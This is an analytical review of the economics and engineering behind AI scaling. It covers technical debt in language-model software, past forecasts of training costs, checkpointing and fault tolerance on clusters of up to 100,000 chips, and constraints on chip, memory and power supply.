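On these figures, software built around language models carries about as much admitted debt as earlier machine-learning software, and somewhat more than other programs. But when the researchers read 377 comments the detector had flagged in language-model projects, 166 were false alarms. If that sample is typical, the true share is about 2.2% rather than 3.95%. The detector's error rate may differ for the other two groups, and the gaps between the groups are so small that such a difference could reverse them.

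The timings are even less reliable. The researchers report that a typical file in the language-model projects went 1,144 days before its first admission of debt. But they also say that development of these projects began in November 2022, only three years before they finished collecting data in November 2025. The projects' age also affects the comparison. An earlier study found that files in machine-learning projects typically acquired their first admission after 10 days. Selvanayagam and colleagues found a figure of 441 days for a sample of the same projects, and suggest that programmers had deleted or stabilised many experimental files in the meantime.

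After removing false alarms and comments too vague to classify, the researchers had 143 comments left, and 22.4% of these fell into types they considered new. The largest group described changes that programmers had put off until somebody else updated a library. Others described workarounds for missing features, such as the lack of an official tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) for Claude 3. Both problems come from building on other people's fast-changing products.

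Aljohani and Do studied software that calls language models through their providers' interfaces, starting from 93,142 files that other researchers had collected by January 2024. Developers admitted debt in 1.77% of the comments left after cleaning. In a sample of 998 such comments, 66 concerned prompts, 45 the model's settings, 43 the frameworks that connect models to other software, 21 the price of using the model, and 6 further training or examples. These make up 18% of the sample, so most of the admitted debt was not specific to language models.

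Research on technical debt in agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps using other software, has so far produced more frameworks than measurements. Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues (2026), in *From AI Technical Debt to Agentic Technical Debt*, reinterpret the 31 types of debt from their earlier review for agents, but add no field data. Hydari, Iqbal and Ramasubbu (2026), in *Modeling Agentic Technical Debt and Stochastic Tax*, also propose a framework, which they illustrate with a simulation of a department that pays invoices. They separate debt, which a company can remove by tidying up its prompts and connections, from a "stochastic tax", the continuing cost of monitoring, retries, human review and retesting after a provider changes its model. A company bears this cost for as long as it uses agents, even if it has no debt, because an agent may handle the same request differently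 each time. *Watts and Debts of Agentic Frameworks* (2026) is the plan for a study of whether agent software with more admitted debt also uses more energy.

### Upkeep and company adoption

*The Deployment Wall* (Costa, 2026) argues that deployment, rather than model quality, holds companies back. Deployment here means connecting models to company data, controlling access, meeting security rules, and changing how people work. Costa works for HCLTech, an IT services company, and draws on his own experience and on surveys from 2024 and 2025. He cites a 2025 study by MIT's Project NANDA, based on 150 interviews, about 350 survey responses and 300 deployments, which found that about 95% of companies' generative AI pilots had no measurable effect on profit or loss. Meanwhile, companies' spending on generative AI tripled in a single year to about $37 billion.

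Costa models this as six stages, each of which eliminates some projects. If 60% of projects passed each stage, about 5% would pass all six (0.6^6 = 0.047), in line with the MIT result. Costa describes his rates as illustrative, and many other combinations of rates would also give 5%, so the match isn't evidence for the model.

The 95% figure is also weak evidence about upkeep. A pilot that never enters regular service has had hardly any upkeep, and most of the obstacles Costa describes come up before launch. A company might abandon a pilot because it expects high running costs, but the figure doesn't separate that reason from the others. One of the seven projects that Arpteg and colleagues studied, a detector of automated poker players, ended early despite promising results because nobody could predict how well the finished product would work. The most relevant survey evidence comes from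 a 2025 survey of corporate buyers by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. According to Costa's summary, it shows that integration and maintenance dominate the cost. Integration is largely a one-off expense, though, and the summary doesn't give maintenance's share of the total.

Upkeep probably slows some companies' use of AI, but these studies don't show by how much. They give even less reason to think that upkeep slows the growth of AI capability. Frontier developers can train their next model before customers finish integrating the last one, and the best models improved faster after September 2024 than models without reasoning had. Slow adoption could still hold developers back by reducing the revenue that pays for training.

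The upkeep of developers' own software could also affect capability. When developers train a new model, they can replace the old one's parameters, whereas DEC had to carry thousands of old rules forward. But developers reuse much of the surrounding code and many of the data pipelines. In the projects that Selvanayagam and colleagues examined, 23% of the admitted debt concerned pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. Those projects were publicly available ones, and the study did not measure how much research time the debt took up.

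## Forecasts that training would become unaffordable, since 2018

While companies struggled to maintain learned models, the computation used to train the largest ones was growing much faster than computers were getting cheaper. From 2018, several researchers tried to work out when training would cost more than anyone could pay.

### OpenAI's trend and the first replies

These forecasts started from OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018), better known as "AI and Compute". OpenAI estimated the computation used to train well-known AI systems, from AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition program, to AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that taught itself to play Go. When a paper described a system in enough detail, OpenAI counted the operations for one training example and multiplied them by the number of examples and the number of passes through the data. Otherwise it multiplied the number of chips by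 the training time and the chips' speed, which it usually assumed was a third of their maximum. OpenAI could use both methods for AlexNet, and the results differed by only 7%.

Compute for the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months, or about 11.5x a year (2^(12/3.4)). Before then, it had doubled roughly every two years. OpenAI expected cost to end this growth eventually, but thought the growth could continue for several more years. The largest runs still used hardware that cost less than $10 million to buy, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware.

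Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, calculated how long the money would last. If the cost of the largest run rises tenfold every t years, then

years left = t × log10(most anyone would pay / cost today).

Carey estimated that AlphaGo Zero cost about $10 million, including the experiments before the final run. After allowing for cheaper chips, he estimated that the cost of the largest experiments was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. He assumed that a company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, about the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google. For the US government he assumed a limit of $200 billion, or 1% of gross domestic product (GDP), roughly the share spent on the Manhattan Project. On these assumptions, companies would no longer be able to afford the largest experiments in 2022 or early 2023, and the government in 2023 or 2024. Specialised chips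 that made compute a further 1,000 times cheaper would delay these dates by three to four years.

The assumed spending ceiling hardly matters because the cost grows exponentially, so ten times as much money would extend the trend by only 1.1 to 1.4 years. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had told a committee of the US House of Representatives that he expected the trend to last five more years, which Carey considered bold.

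Ben Garfinkel drew a gloomier conclusion from the same trend, according to *On AI and Compute*, a forum post that compares the replies. He argued that if recent progress had required such an enormous increase in compute, people should lower their expectations for further increases.

### Why each improvement multiplies the bill

Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, put numbers on this worry. They searched 1,058 papers for results in image classification, object detection, question answering, translation and the recognition of names in text, and compared error rates with the computation that produced them. They fitted a power law:

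compute = constant × (1/error)^k.

Under this law, each halving of the error takes 2^k times as much compute. Thompson and colleagues argued from statistical theory that k should be at least 4 for the networks they studied. Random error falls at best with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes at least four times as many examples. These networks have more parameters than training examples, so they need at least four times as many parameters too. Training compute is proportional to parameters times examples, so it grows by a factor of at least 16, or 2^4.

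The data suggested much higher values of k. For ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, Thompson and colleagues estimated k at about 9 (95% interval 7 to 13.9) by counting the operations in one pass through the network, and at about 14 by using the number, speed and running time of the training chips. Their estimates were 7.7 for question answering and around 50 for the other three tasks.

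The best ImageNet model in the projections had an error rate of 11.5% and cost about $1 million to train. To reach 5%, the error has to fall by a factor of 2.3. If the exponent k is 14, this takes 2.3^14, or about 116,000 times as much compute, which would cost over $100 billion. If k is 9, it takes 1,800 times as much compute and costs $1.8 billion. At the theoretical minimum of 4, it would cost only $28 million. Small differences in k therefore determine whether the target is affordable, and the data did not establish k precisely. An exponential curve fitted the data about as well as the power law, and implied a cost of 10^19 dollars for the same target.

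Thompson and colleagues used the figures to show how much more efficient hardware and methods would have to become. They didn't expect anyone to pay such sums, and they gave no date by which progress would stop. Their data also showed that three years of better methods had been worth about as much as a tenfold increase in compute. If methods kept improving at that rate and chips gained 1.49x a year in price-performance, as they have recently, the cost of a fixed target would fall about 3.2x a year, and a bill 100,000 times too high would become affordable in about ten years. But Thompson and colleagues warned that methods might improve more slowly at the cutting edge, or might need more compute to discover.

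The power law also estimates how much a lower error rate costs, but not how much it is worth. A program that gets each step wrong 10% of the time completes a 20-step task without a mistake in about 12% of attempts (0.9^20). Halving the error rate to 5% raises that to 36%. A customer may pay far more for the second program, so steeply rising costs don't by themselves show that developers will stop paying.

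### A deadline of 2026

Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, extended OpenAI's trend for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. They measured training in petaFLOPS-days, the work of a computer that performs 10^15 operations a second for a whole day. One of these cost about $450 on Google's rented chips. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 (2020) had taken about 3,600 petaFLOPS-days, or $1.65 million at full chip speed. Extending the trend at constant prices gave the following costs for the largest run:

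| Date on the trend | Cost of the largest run | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2021 | Over $450 million | |
| October 2022 | $3.5 billion | The National Ignition Facility, a US laser laboratory |
| May 2023 | $13.25 billion | The search for the Higgs boson |
| October 2024 | About $450 billion | A year of the Apollo program, as a share of today's economy |
| June 2026 | More than US GDP | |

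The cost of the training run would exceed US GDP in November 2026 if the compute that a dollar buys doubled every four years, or in May 2027 if it doubled every two years. Lohn and Musser also estimated that about 35 million AI chips entered data centres each year. By December 2025, the trend would require every chip in the world's data centres to work on one model for three years. If their chip estimate were ten times too low, this would happen only a year later.

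They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years, and might have broken already. GPT-3 had used less than a fifth of the compute expected from the trend at its release date. They expected AI to keep improving, but more through better algorithms and specialised systems than through increases in compute.

Their guess about GPT-4 was fairly close. Assuming it would have 100 times as many parameters as GPT-3, they calculated that training it would take at least 450,000 petaFLOPS-days and cost about $200 million. Epoch AI later estimated 2.1 × 10^25 operations, or about 243,000 petaFLOPS-days. Under OpenAI's old trend, the figure would have been around 20 million petaFLOPS-days by March 2023, when GPT-4 was released, so the trend had clearly stopped holding by then.

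CSET's later *Summary of Scaling AI* concluded from the slower growth that demand for the largest models seemed to be weakening. By contrast, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) thought effective compute could reach about a million times GPT-4's level with private money alone, though rising costs might leave only a few companies at the frontier.

### What the money pays for

In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated costs from equipment prices instead of extending a trend in compute. They selected 41 models that were among the ten most compute-intensive when released. For each, they estimated how much value the chips, servers and network lost during the final training run, and added the cost of electricity. These estimates gave the growth rate mentioned earlier, 2.4x per year since 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0x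 to 2.9x. Starting from $40 million for GPT-4, they projected that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027. The growth rates at the two ends of the interval give about $560 million and $2.3 billion.

The equipment used to train GPT-4 cost about $800 million to buy. Only a twentieth of that was counted as a cost of the training run, because OpenAI could keep using the equipment afterwards. A company therefore needs far more money in advance than the cost of a run suggests. Cottier and colleagues expected that only the best-funded organisations would be able to train frontier models.

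For GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B, they also estimated the cost of development from the first experiments to publication:

| Part of development cost | Range across the four models |
|---|---|
| Computing hardware | 47–64% |
| Research staff, including company shares | 29–49% |
| Energy | 2–6% |

Doubling the price of electricity would add at most 6% to the total cost. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, the hardware cost of development rose from $4 million to $90 million, but staff costs rose at a similar rate, so their share changed little. The estimates exclude the cost of buying training data and the cost of data centre buildings.

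Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as its final run, which would make the final run 25–83% of the total. Denain and Wu later found shares between 10% and 23% at OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax, all below that range. One reason is that they divided the cost of the final run by all of a company's spending on research compute, including work on models it never released. They also compared dollars rather than operations, which makes the share of experiments larger.

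Denain and Wu took total spending from company documents or press-based estimates. For most final runs, they converted the number of operations into chip-hours and assumed a rent of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Their result for MiniMax depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Excluding all Hailuo models from the final runs reduces MiniMax's share to about 12%, but this is too low because the total still includes research spending on Hailuo.

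The difference between a final run and the research behind it caused much confusion over DeepSeek-V3, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. DeepSeek reported that training took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. That figure is plausible for the final run, since Denain and Wu's range of rents would give $4.2 million to $8.4 million. But DeepSeek stated that it had left out earlier research and experiments. If the final run made up the same share of research compute as at the other three companies, which it may not have, the total would have been between $25 million and $58 million, excluding staff and data.

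The fair comparison for DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million training run is GPT-4's final run, which cost an estimated $40 million. At rental prices the figure might be $80 million, since Cottier and colleagues found that using these prices roughly doubles the estimates on average. DeepSeek-V3 then looks 7 to 14 times cheaper to train than GPT-4, which was released 21 months earlier. Comparing the $5.6 million with the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024 gives a ratio of nearly 900, but that compares one run with a year of research.

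Whether a developer can afford a training run also depends on its whole research budget. A developer that spends a tenth of its research compute budget on final training runs needs a $10 billion budget to pay for a $1 billion run. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025, 42% of its expenses.

### How the forecasts turned out

| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome |
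|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | Growth of about 11.5x a year could last several more years | Growth has averaged about 5x a year since 2020 |
| Carey, 2018 | Companies can't keep up with the trend beyond early 2023 | They fell behind it, but at a small fraction of his $20 billion ceiling |
| Thompson and colleagues, 2020 | Costs become prohibitive unless efficiency improves greatly; no date | Efficiency improved, and developers also spent far more |
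| Lohn and Musser, 2022 | The trend breaks by about the start of 2025, if it hasn't already | Correct, but compute kept growing quickly |
| Cottier and colleagues, 2024 | A $1 billion run by the start of 2027 | On course, judging by Grok 4 |

Lohn and Musser were right about the break, but lack of money is a poor explanation for why it began. A model on the trend would have cost only $9.4 million in mid-2020, which any large technology company could have paid. OpenAI's analysis suggests another explanation. Most of the early results it covered used one to eight chips, so researchers could multiply their compute by learning to use more existing chips. Thompson and colleagues note that AlexNet trained on two chips and that an image-recognition model from 2019 used about 1,000. Another 500-fold increase would have required half a million chips and much harder engineering, for an uncertain return.

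The predicted dates were wrong mainly because compute grew more slowly than forecast. In Lohn and Musser's middle case, compute grows 11.5x a year and the amount a dollar buys grows 1.19x, so costs rise 9.7x a year. Epoch AI's current figures are 5x and 1.49x, so costs rise 3.4x a year. Over five years, costs would rise 85,000-fold at the first rate and 430-fold at the second. On a logarithmic scale, slower compute growth accounts for about four fifths of the gap and cheaper chips for one fifth. The price figures go back only to 2023, so the split is approximate.

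Budgets meanwhile grew beyond what Carey had thought possible for a company. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed $50 billion to compute in 2026, two and a half times his ceiling, although this covers far more than one experiment. Single runs remained much smaller. Grok 4 cost about $500 million in 2025, a fortieth of the ceiling but well above Cottier and colleagues' trend, which would have reached about $310 million by mid-2025. If the cost of the largest run had grown 2.4x a year from Grok 4's level, it would have passed $1 billion in the spring of 2026. This is an extrapolation, and successive models don't always use more compute. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on the later stages of training, using a smaller model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said in April 2024 that a run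 that year would cost close to $1 billion. His forecast looks too early, since all of OpenAI's final runs in 2024 together cost about half that.

Better methods made up for much of the slowdown in compute growth. Lohn and Musser report that matching AlexNet took 25 times fewer operations in 2018 than in 2012, an improvement of 1.7x a year. Combined with 11.5x growth in compute, this means effective compute grew about 20x a year. The more recent figures, 5x for compute and perhaps 3x for methods, give about 15x. The two efficiency estimates concern different tasks, image recognition and language, and the second is very uncertain. Lohn and Musser had doubted that better methods and hardware would fully compensate for slower growth in compute, and on these figures there was a modest shortfall. Their expectation that developers would rely less on scale has been less accurate, because training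 compute for the leading language models has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020.

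## Keeping a training run going on thousands of chips, since 2021

Developers got much of this extra compute by connecting more chips. Meta trained its language model OPT-175B on 992 chips in 2021 and 2022, used 16,384 for Llama 3 (2024), and by early 2026 had tested a training system on about 98,000. Chips and the machines around them occasionally fail, so a larger cluster has more failures, and a single failure can stop the whole run.

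### How a run stops and restarts

Large training runs are usually synchronous, meaning that all the chips take each step together. Several groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process different text. Each group calculates gradients, which are proposed changes to the model's parameters. At the end of the step, the groups add up their gradients and apply the same update, which keeps the copies identical. If one chip fails, its group can't finish the step, and the other groups are left waiting for its gradients.

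Engineers regularly save a checkpoint, which is a copy of everything the run needs to continue: the parameters, the internal state of the program that updates them, and the position in the training data. After a failure, they load the latest checkpoint and repeat only the steps taken since then.

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, described an automated version of this procedure in *MegaScale* (2024). Every machine regularly sends a status message to a control program. If a message reports an error or doesn't arrive, the control program halts the run and has the machines test themselves. It then removes the faulty ones, brings in replacements and reloads the checkpoint. Detection and testing took less than 10 minutes on average, and the run could make up the lost steps within 15 minutes.

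Two years earlier, engineers had done far more of this by hand. Meta's report *OPT* (2022) describes at least 35 manual restarts in two months because of hardware failures. Each time, the run stopped while engineers looked for the faulty machines. The team removed over 100 machines and estimated that the run had also restarted automatically more than 70 times. ByteDance's run used over ten times as many chips and restarted more than 100 times in several weeks, but software dealt with over 90% of the faults. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's later run had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and only three needed significant manual work.

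### How often to save

Saving too often wastes time because training pauses during each save, while saving too rarely means repeating more work after a failure. Suppose that each save stops training for a time s, that the run saves after every interval I, that failures occur every M on average, and that a restart takes r. The share of time lost is then roughly

s/I + I/(2M) + r/M.

The middle term contains I/2 because a failure comes, on average, halfway between two saves. A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

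best interval = √(2sM), with a loss of √(2s/M) from saving and repeated work.

The formula holds as long as the interval and the restart are short compared with M. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024), a study of two Meta clusters, uses a fuller version that also counts the time a job spends waiting for free machines. It found that M is roughly inversely proportional to the number of chips. Jobs on 8 chips ran for 47.7 days between failures, while jobs on 128 times as many chips (1,024) ran for 7.9 hours, about 1/145 as long.

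Llama 3's training was interrupted 466 times over 54 days. Of these interruptions, 47 were planned and 419 were unexpected, an average of one unexpected interruption every 3.1 hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have one every 30 minutes.

Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, measured how long a save holds up training on 16,384 chips. A common method that stops all work until the save is complete took about 13 seconds. Their own method took 0.02 seconds, because it copies the data while the chips continue to calculate. With these two save times, and assuming that a restart takes 10 minutes, the losses are as follows:

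| | 16,384 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Time between failures | 3.1 hours | 30 minutes |
| Best interval, slow save | 9 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| Time lost to saving and repeated work, slow save | 4.8% | 11.9% |
| Best interval, fast save | 21 seconds | 8.5 seconds |
| Time lost to saving and repeated work, fast save | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Time lost to restarts | 5.4% | 33% |

With the slow save, a run on 16,384 chips loses about 10% of its time in total, and Meta reported that Llama 3 spent more than 90% of the time on useful training. Fast saves eliminate almost all the time lost to checkpoints, even at 100,000 chips. A step at that scale takes about 20 seconds, so the run can't save every 8.5 seconds, but saving after every step would still lose only 0.6% of the time.

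Restarts are a bigger problem than checkpoints because the time lost to restarts rises in proportion to the number of chips, while the time lost to checkpoints rises only with the square root of that number. To keep the loss from restarts at 5.4%, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have to recover from each failure in about 1.6 minutes.

### Faults that don't stop the run

Some defective chips keep working but occasionally produce a wrong number without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Because all groups of chips add up their gradients, one wrong number can reach every copy of the model. Google expected such errors to affect training every week or two, according to its report *Gemini* (2023).

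Silent corruption and other numerical errors are rare but take a long time to trace. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) lists 678 interruptions in a Meta run on about 32,000 chips. Only 37 involved these errors, and they came from seven machines, but finding each cause took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion suddenly jumped to enormous values. ByteDance found that Nvidia's own diagnostic tool caught only about 70% of such faults.

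Google now repeats any step with suspicious results and compares the chips' intermediate values to find the chip whose values differ. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), earlier searches could take many hours, and engineers then had to repeat a large number of possibly corrupt steps. Google's newest training chip, Ironwood, also repeats random samples of its own calculations when parts of the chip would otherwise be idle. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports that this does not slow the chip down and has exposed defective chips that every other test had missed.

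Other chips need protection in software. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) kept the training of two small models close to an error-free run. Their method added 1.65–6.76% to the running time, about as much as Meta's 32,000-chip run lost to interruptions. Training without protection is risky because the damage may go unnoticed. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) found that the training loss, the usual measure of a model's prediction error, could stay much the same while the parameters drifted away from their correct values.

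Slow machines also waste time, since every group has to wait for its slowest machine. ByteDance found that about 0.5% of its machines were substantially slower than the rest. If machines are slow independently of one another, a run on 1,250 of them (10,000 chips at eight per machine) has a 0.2% chance of including no slow ones (0.995^1250). Some of these slow machines took about 10% longer to do the same calculations. Removing them raised the share of the chips' peak speed that the run achieved by about 0.7%. The usual measure of useful training time doesn't capture this loss, because it counts all of a slow step as useful.

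The training loss may also rise suddenly, and sometimes the model never recovers. Bad data, unsuitable settings and hardware errors can all cause these spikes, so engineers often have to act before they know the cause. The OPT-175B team changed settings in the middle of the run. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) describes how engineers training Falcon-180B on 4,096 chips went back to the last checkpoint before a spike and skipped a billion tokens of text. Llama 3 had few spikes and needed no such corrections, so larger runs don't necessarily have more spikes.

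### Whether the tools have kept up

Multiplying the number of chips by the average time between interruptions of the whole job gives the total chip running time per interruption. Where Meta gives its rate per server, the estimates below assume eight chips per server.

| Meta run | Chips | Chip-hours per interruption | Time in useful training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | 992 | At most 14,000 | |
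| Llama 3 | 16,384 | 51,000 | Over 90% |
| Large run reported in 2026 | About 32,000 | 83,000 | 95–97% |
| Estimate for a still larger cluster | 100,000 | 30,000 | 44% with older methods |

Between OPT-175B and the 32,000-chip run, the number of chips grew 33-fold, but the time between interruptions fell only from about 14 hours to 2.5. OPT-175B's figure covers only hardware failures, so the comparison makes that run look more reliable than it was. Meta lost a smaller share of time on 32,000 chips than it may have lost on half as many, so the tools more than kept up with the growth in chips over this range.

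ByteDance made similar progress without a larger cluster. The share of time its chips spent on useful training rose from over 90% in the MegaScale run to as much as 97% in a three-month run on 9,600 chips. Wan and colleagues attribute this partly to spare machines that are already running and tested, and partly to faster detection. Their system detects a lost chip within 10 seconds, compared with about 10 minutes for standard software. It also removes a whole group of machines when one or two of them may be faulty, because searching longer for the fault would leave thousands of chips idle.

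Meta's methods stopped working well at around 100,000 chips. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that at that scale a failure occurs every 18 minutes and recovery takes up to 10, leaving as little as 8 minutes of useful work, or 44% of the time. Failures would be nearly three times as frequent as the rate on 32,000 chips implies. Such variation isn't unusual, as the failure rate in one of Meta's research clusters changed sevenfold within a year. Recovery also takes longer on larger clusters, partly because reconnecting the chips took 17 seconds with 16,000 of them and about 200 seconds with 98,000. If only 44% of the time is useful, tripling the chips from 32,000 would yield only 1.4 times as much training.

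The remedy was to let the rest of the cluster keep training when some chips failed. Meta divided 98,000 chips into 12 groups of 8,192, each with its own copy of the model, and deliberately shut one group down. The other 11 dropped it from the exchange of gradients and kept training. When the missing group was ready to rejoin, it copied the current state from a healthy group and contributed zeros to the next gradient sum, so it ended that step with the same parameters as the others.

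Meta calculates that this reduces the complete standstill from 10 minutes to 3. For the other 7 minutes, 11 of the 12 groups are working, so the useful share is

(8 + 7 × 11/12)/18 = 80%.

That figure is somewhat optimistic, and it rests on a single short test. In the test, training stopped for about 3 minutes when the group shut down and for another 100 seconds when it returned. The figure is based on a total of 3 minutes, which seems to assume that two later corrections work as intended, and Meta had not yet repeated the test with them. The measured delays would give a share of about 72%. Meta also trained much smaller models on 256 chips to see whether losing groups harms the finished model, and found no lasting effect.

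Google has used a similar method in production. When some chips fail, training continues on the rest at around 97% of full speed, and each interruption delays training by tens of seconds instead of 10 minutes or more. The Gemini 2.5 training run made progress 93% of the time, using several 8,960-chip clusters in different data centres. The figure for Gemini 1.0, which Google trained at a smaller scale, was 97%, so the share of time lost has grown slightly despite better tools.

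Frontier training compute grows about 5x a year, so these losses can be expressed as delays. Losing 7% of the compute, as Google did, puts a developer about 16 days behind where it would have been with perfect hardware (ln(1/0.93)/ln 5 = 0.045 years). Losing 20% means a delay of seven weeks, and losing 56% means six months. Failures would therefore have become a serious obstacle at 100,000 chips if developers had kept the older methods. With the new methods, failures cause a modest delay, and growth slows only if the share of compute lost keeps rising.

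### The engineers behind a run, and who is shut out

Automation spared engineers much of the work of restarting runs, but they had to build and maintain the software that did it. ByteDance's system contains about 40,000 lines of code. Meta wrote a program that simulates a 100,000-chip run on ordinary processors, because it couldn't regularly test its software on that many real chips. In one simulation, the step that determines which groups of chips were still working took 9 seconds, and engineers cut it to 0.7 seconds before the real cluster was available.

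Engineers also cause interruptions because they keep changing the program during runs that last months, to speed it up and to adjust the training. Such changes accounted for 17% of all incidents on ByteDance's platform over three months. A run with a newer type of model had 125 incidents in one month, while one with a more conventional model had 175 in three months. New methods therefore need more maintenance until engineers have fixed their faults.

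These reports describe the number of interventions better than the number of people involved. Practice also varies widely. *L4* (2025) studied jobs that used 941 chips on average and found that 89.9% of failures required detailed manual analysis of log files. A company with weaker tools may need more labour for a small run than Meta needed for a much larger one.

Failures alone don't prevent small teams from training large models. At Llama 3's failure rate, a run on 480 chips would stop every four or five days. The open-source project *LLM360 K2* (2025) trained a model with 65 billion parameters on that many chips. It had hardware trouble almost every week, which it handled by keeping four spare machines for the sixty in use. That is a reserve of nearly 7%, compared with 0.4% at ByteDance, which kept four spares for 1,024 machines.

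Teams that share or rent machines face extra problems. According to the *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), the team that trained the Salamandra models on a shared cluster had to resubmit interrupted jobs by hand and, after the cluster opened to other users, wait for enough free machines. The Falcon team received a new, anonymous set of rented machines at every restart, so it couldn't keep a record of the suspect ones. Cloud companies can supply some of the skill that teams lack. Amazon's *HLAT* (2024) reports that an experimental run without automatic recovery was in operation 77.8% of the time, and a later run with it 98.8%.

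The barrier is much higher for teams that want to train on tens of thousands of chips. They need their own specialists and software as well as money for the chips, and they can gain much of the experience only by running a cluster of that size. Salpekar and colleagues say that almost no company can afford to repeat experiments at full scale. Outside researchers have to rely on smaller clusters or simulations. For example, *SPARe* (2026) tested a combination of checkpoints and duplicated work on a simulated cluster of 600,000 chips.

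## Shortages of chips, memory and power, since 2023

Before a developer can train on 100,000 chips, manufacturers have to make them, and someone has to build a data centre with enough electricity to run them. Spending more speeds this up only to a limited extent. A developer can outbid others for this year's chips, but the total supply depends on factories that chipmakers began to build or equip years ago. If all buyers offer more, prices rise immediately, but the extra chips arrive later.

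This mattered little at first. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), manufacturers were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Chip factories can easily switch to new designs, so chipmakers could use existing capacity for AI. The world's AI compute has grown 1,000-fold since the start of 2022. But a factory can make that switch only once, and further growth then depends on new equipment and factories.

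### From the factory to the power supply

An AI chip has three critical components, which Epoch AI tracks separately. Logic dies are the pieces of silicon that do the calculations. High-bandwidth memory stores data and feeds it to the logic dies at high speed. Advanced packaging joins the two into one unit. A shortage of any one of them limits how many chips can be finished. Buyers also have few alternative suppliers, because a single company in Taiwan manufactures almost all AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*.

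Epoch AI has estimated how long a developer must wait for more compute as its needs grow. The amounts below are the developer's total investment in compute, not the price of the building or factory.

| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
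| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

A chipmaker upgrading a factory waits 12–18 months for new machines, which come largely from the Dutch company ASML. It then has to install them and raise the share of usable chips to a normal level. Building a new factory in the United States takes two and a half to three years, and permits can add several more years.

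Some of these waits vary widely. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, whereas Meta expects to need four or five years for Hyperion, which will draw more than 1.5 gigawatts. The waits also overlap, because a company can order chips during construction and open a large site one building at a time. Installation has become faster. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, took about three months to put new hardware into service in early 2025 and weeks by the end of that year.

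### Memory, packaging and electricity

The shortage has been worst in memory and packaging. Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, the four largest designers of AI chips, used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging in 2025 but only about 12% of advanced logic production. They could get more logic dies by outbidding the makers of other products, but there were few other buyers to outbid for memory and packaging, so making more AI chips required producing more of both.

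Memory's share of component spending on these companies' AI chips rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Allowing for uncertainty in all the component costs, the later figure could be anywhere from 54% to 73%. Total component spending grew from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about two thirds of the increase. Newer chips also carry more memory, so this growth alone doesn't prove a shortage. Stronger evidence is that demand for high-bandwidth memory outgrew supply and prices jumped in early 2026, as Epoch AI reports. When memory makes up 63% of a chip's component cost, a 50% rise in its price adds about 32% to that cost. Part of the growth in spending on AI hardware has therefore paid for higher prices rather than more compute.

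CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) went further, calling chip production a binding constraint on that year's build-out of compute. Demand had exceeded many manufacturers' forecasts, and new capacity takes years to build. But output was still growing quickly. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the second. Because the newer chips are more powerful, the compute it shipped doubled, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. A shortage can thus keep the build-out slower than buyers want even while supply grows quickly.

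Electricity is a cheap input but may still be hard to get, because paying more for it doesn't finish a power plant sooner. Large American plants have historically taken two to six years to build. OpenAI's data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later, and the company's internal forecast for 2027 is in the "low double-digit" gigawatts. Reaching 12 gigawatts would take the equivalent of ten new one-gigawatt sites in two years. If construction takes two to six years, most of those sites had to be under way by 2026.

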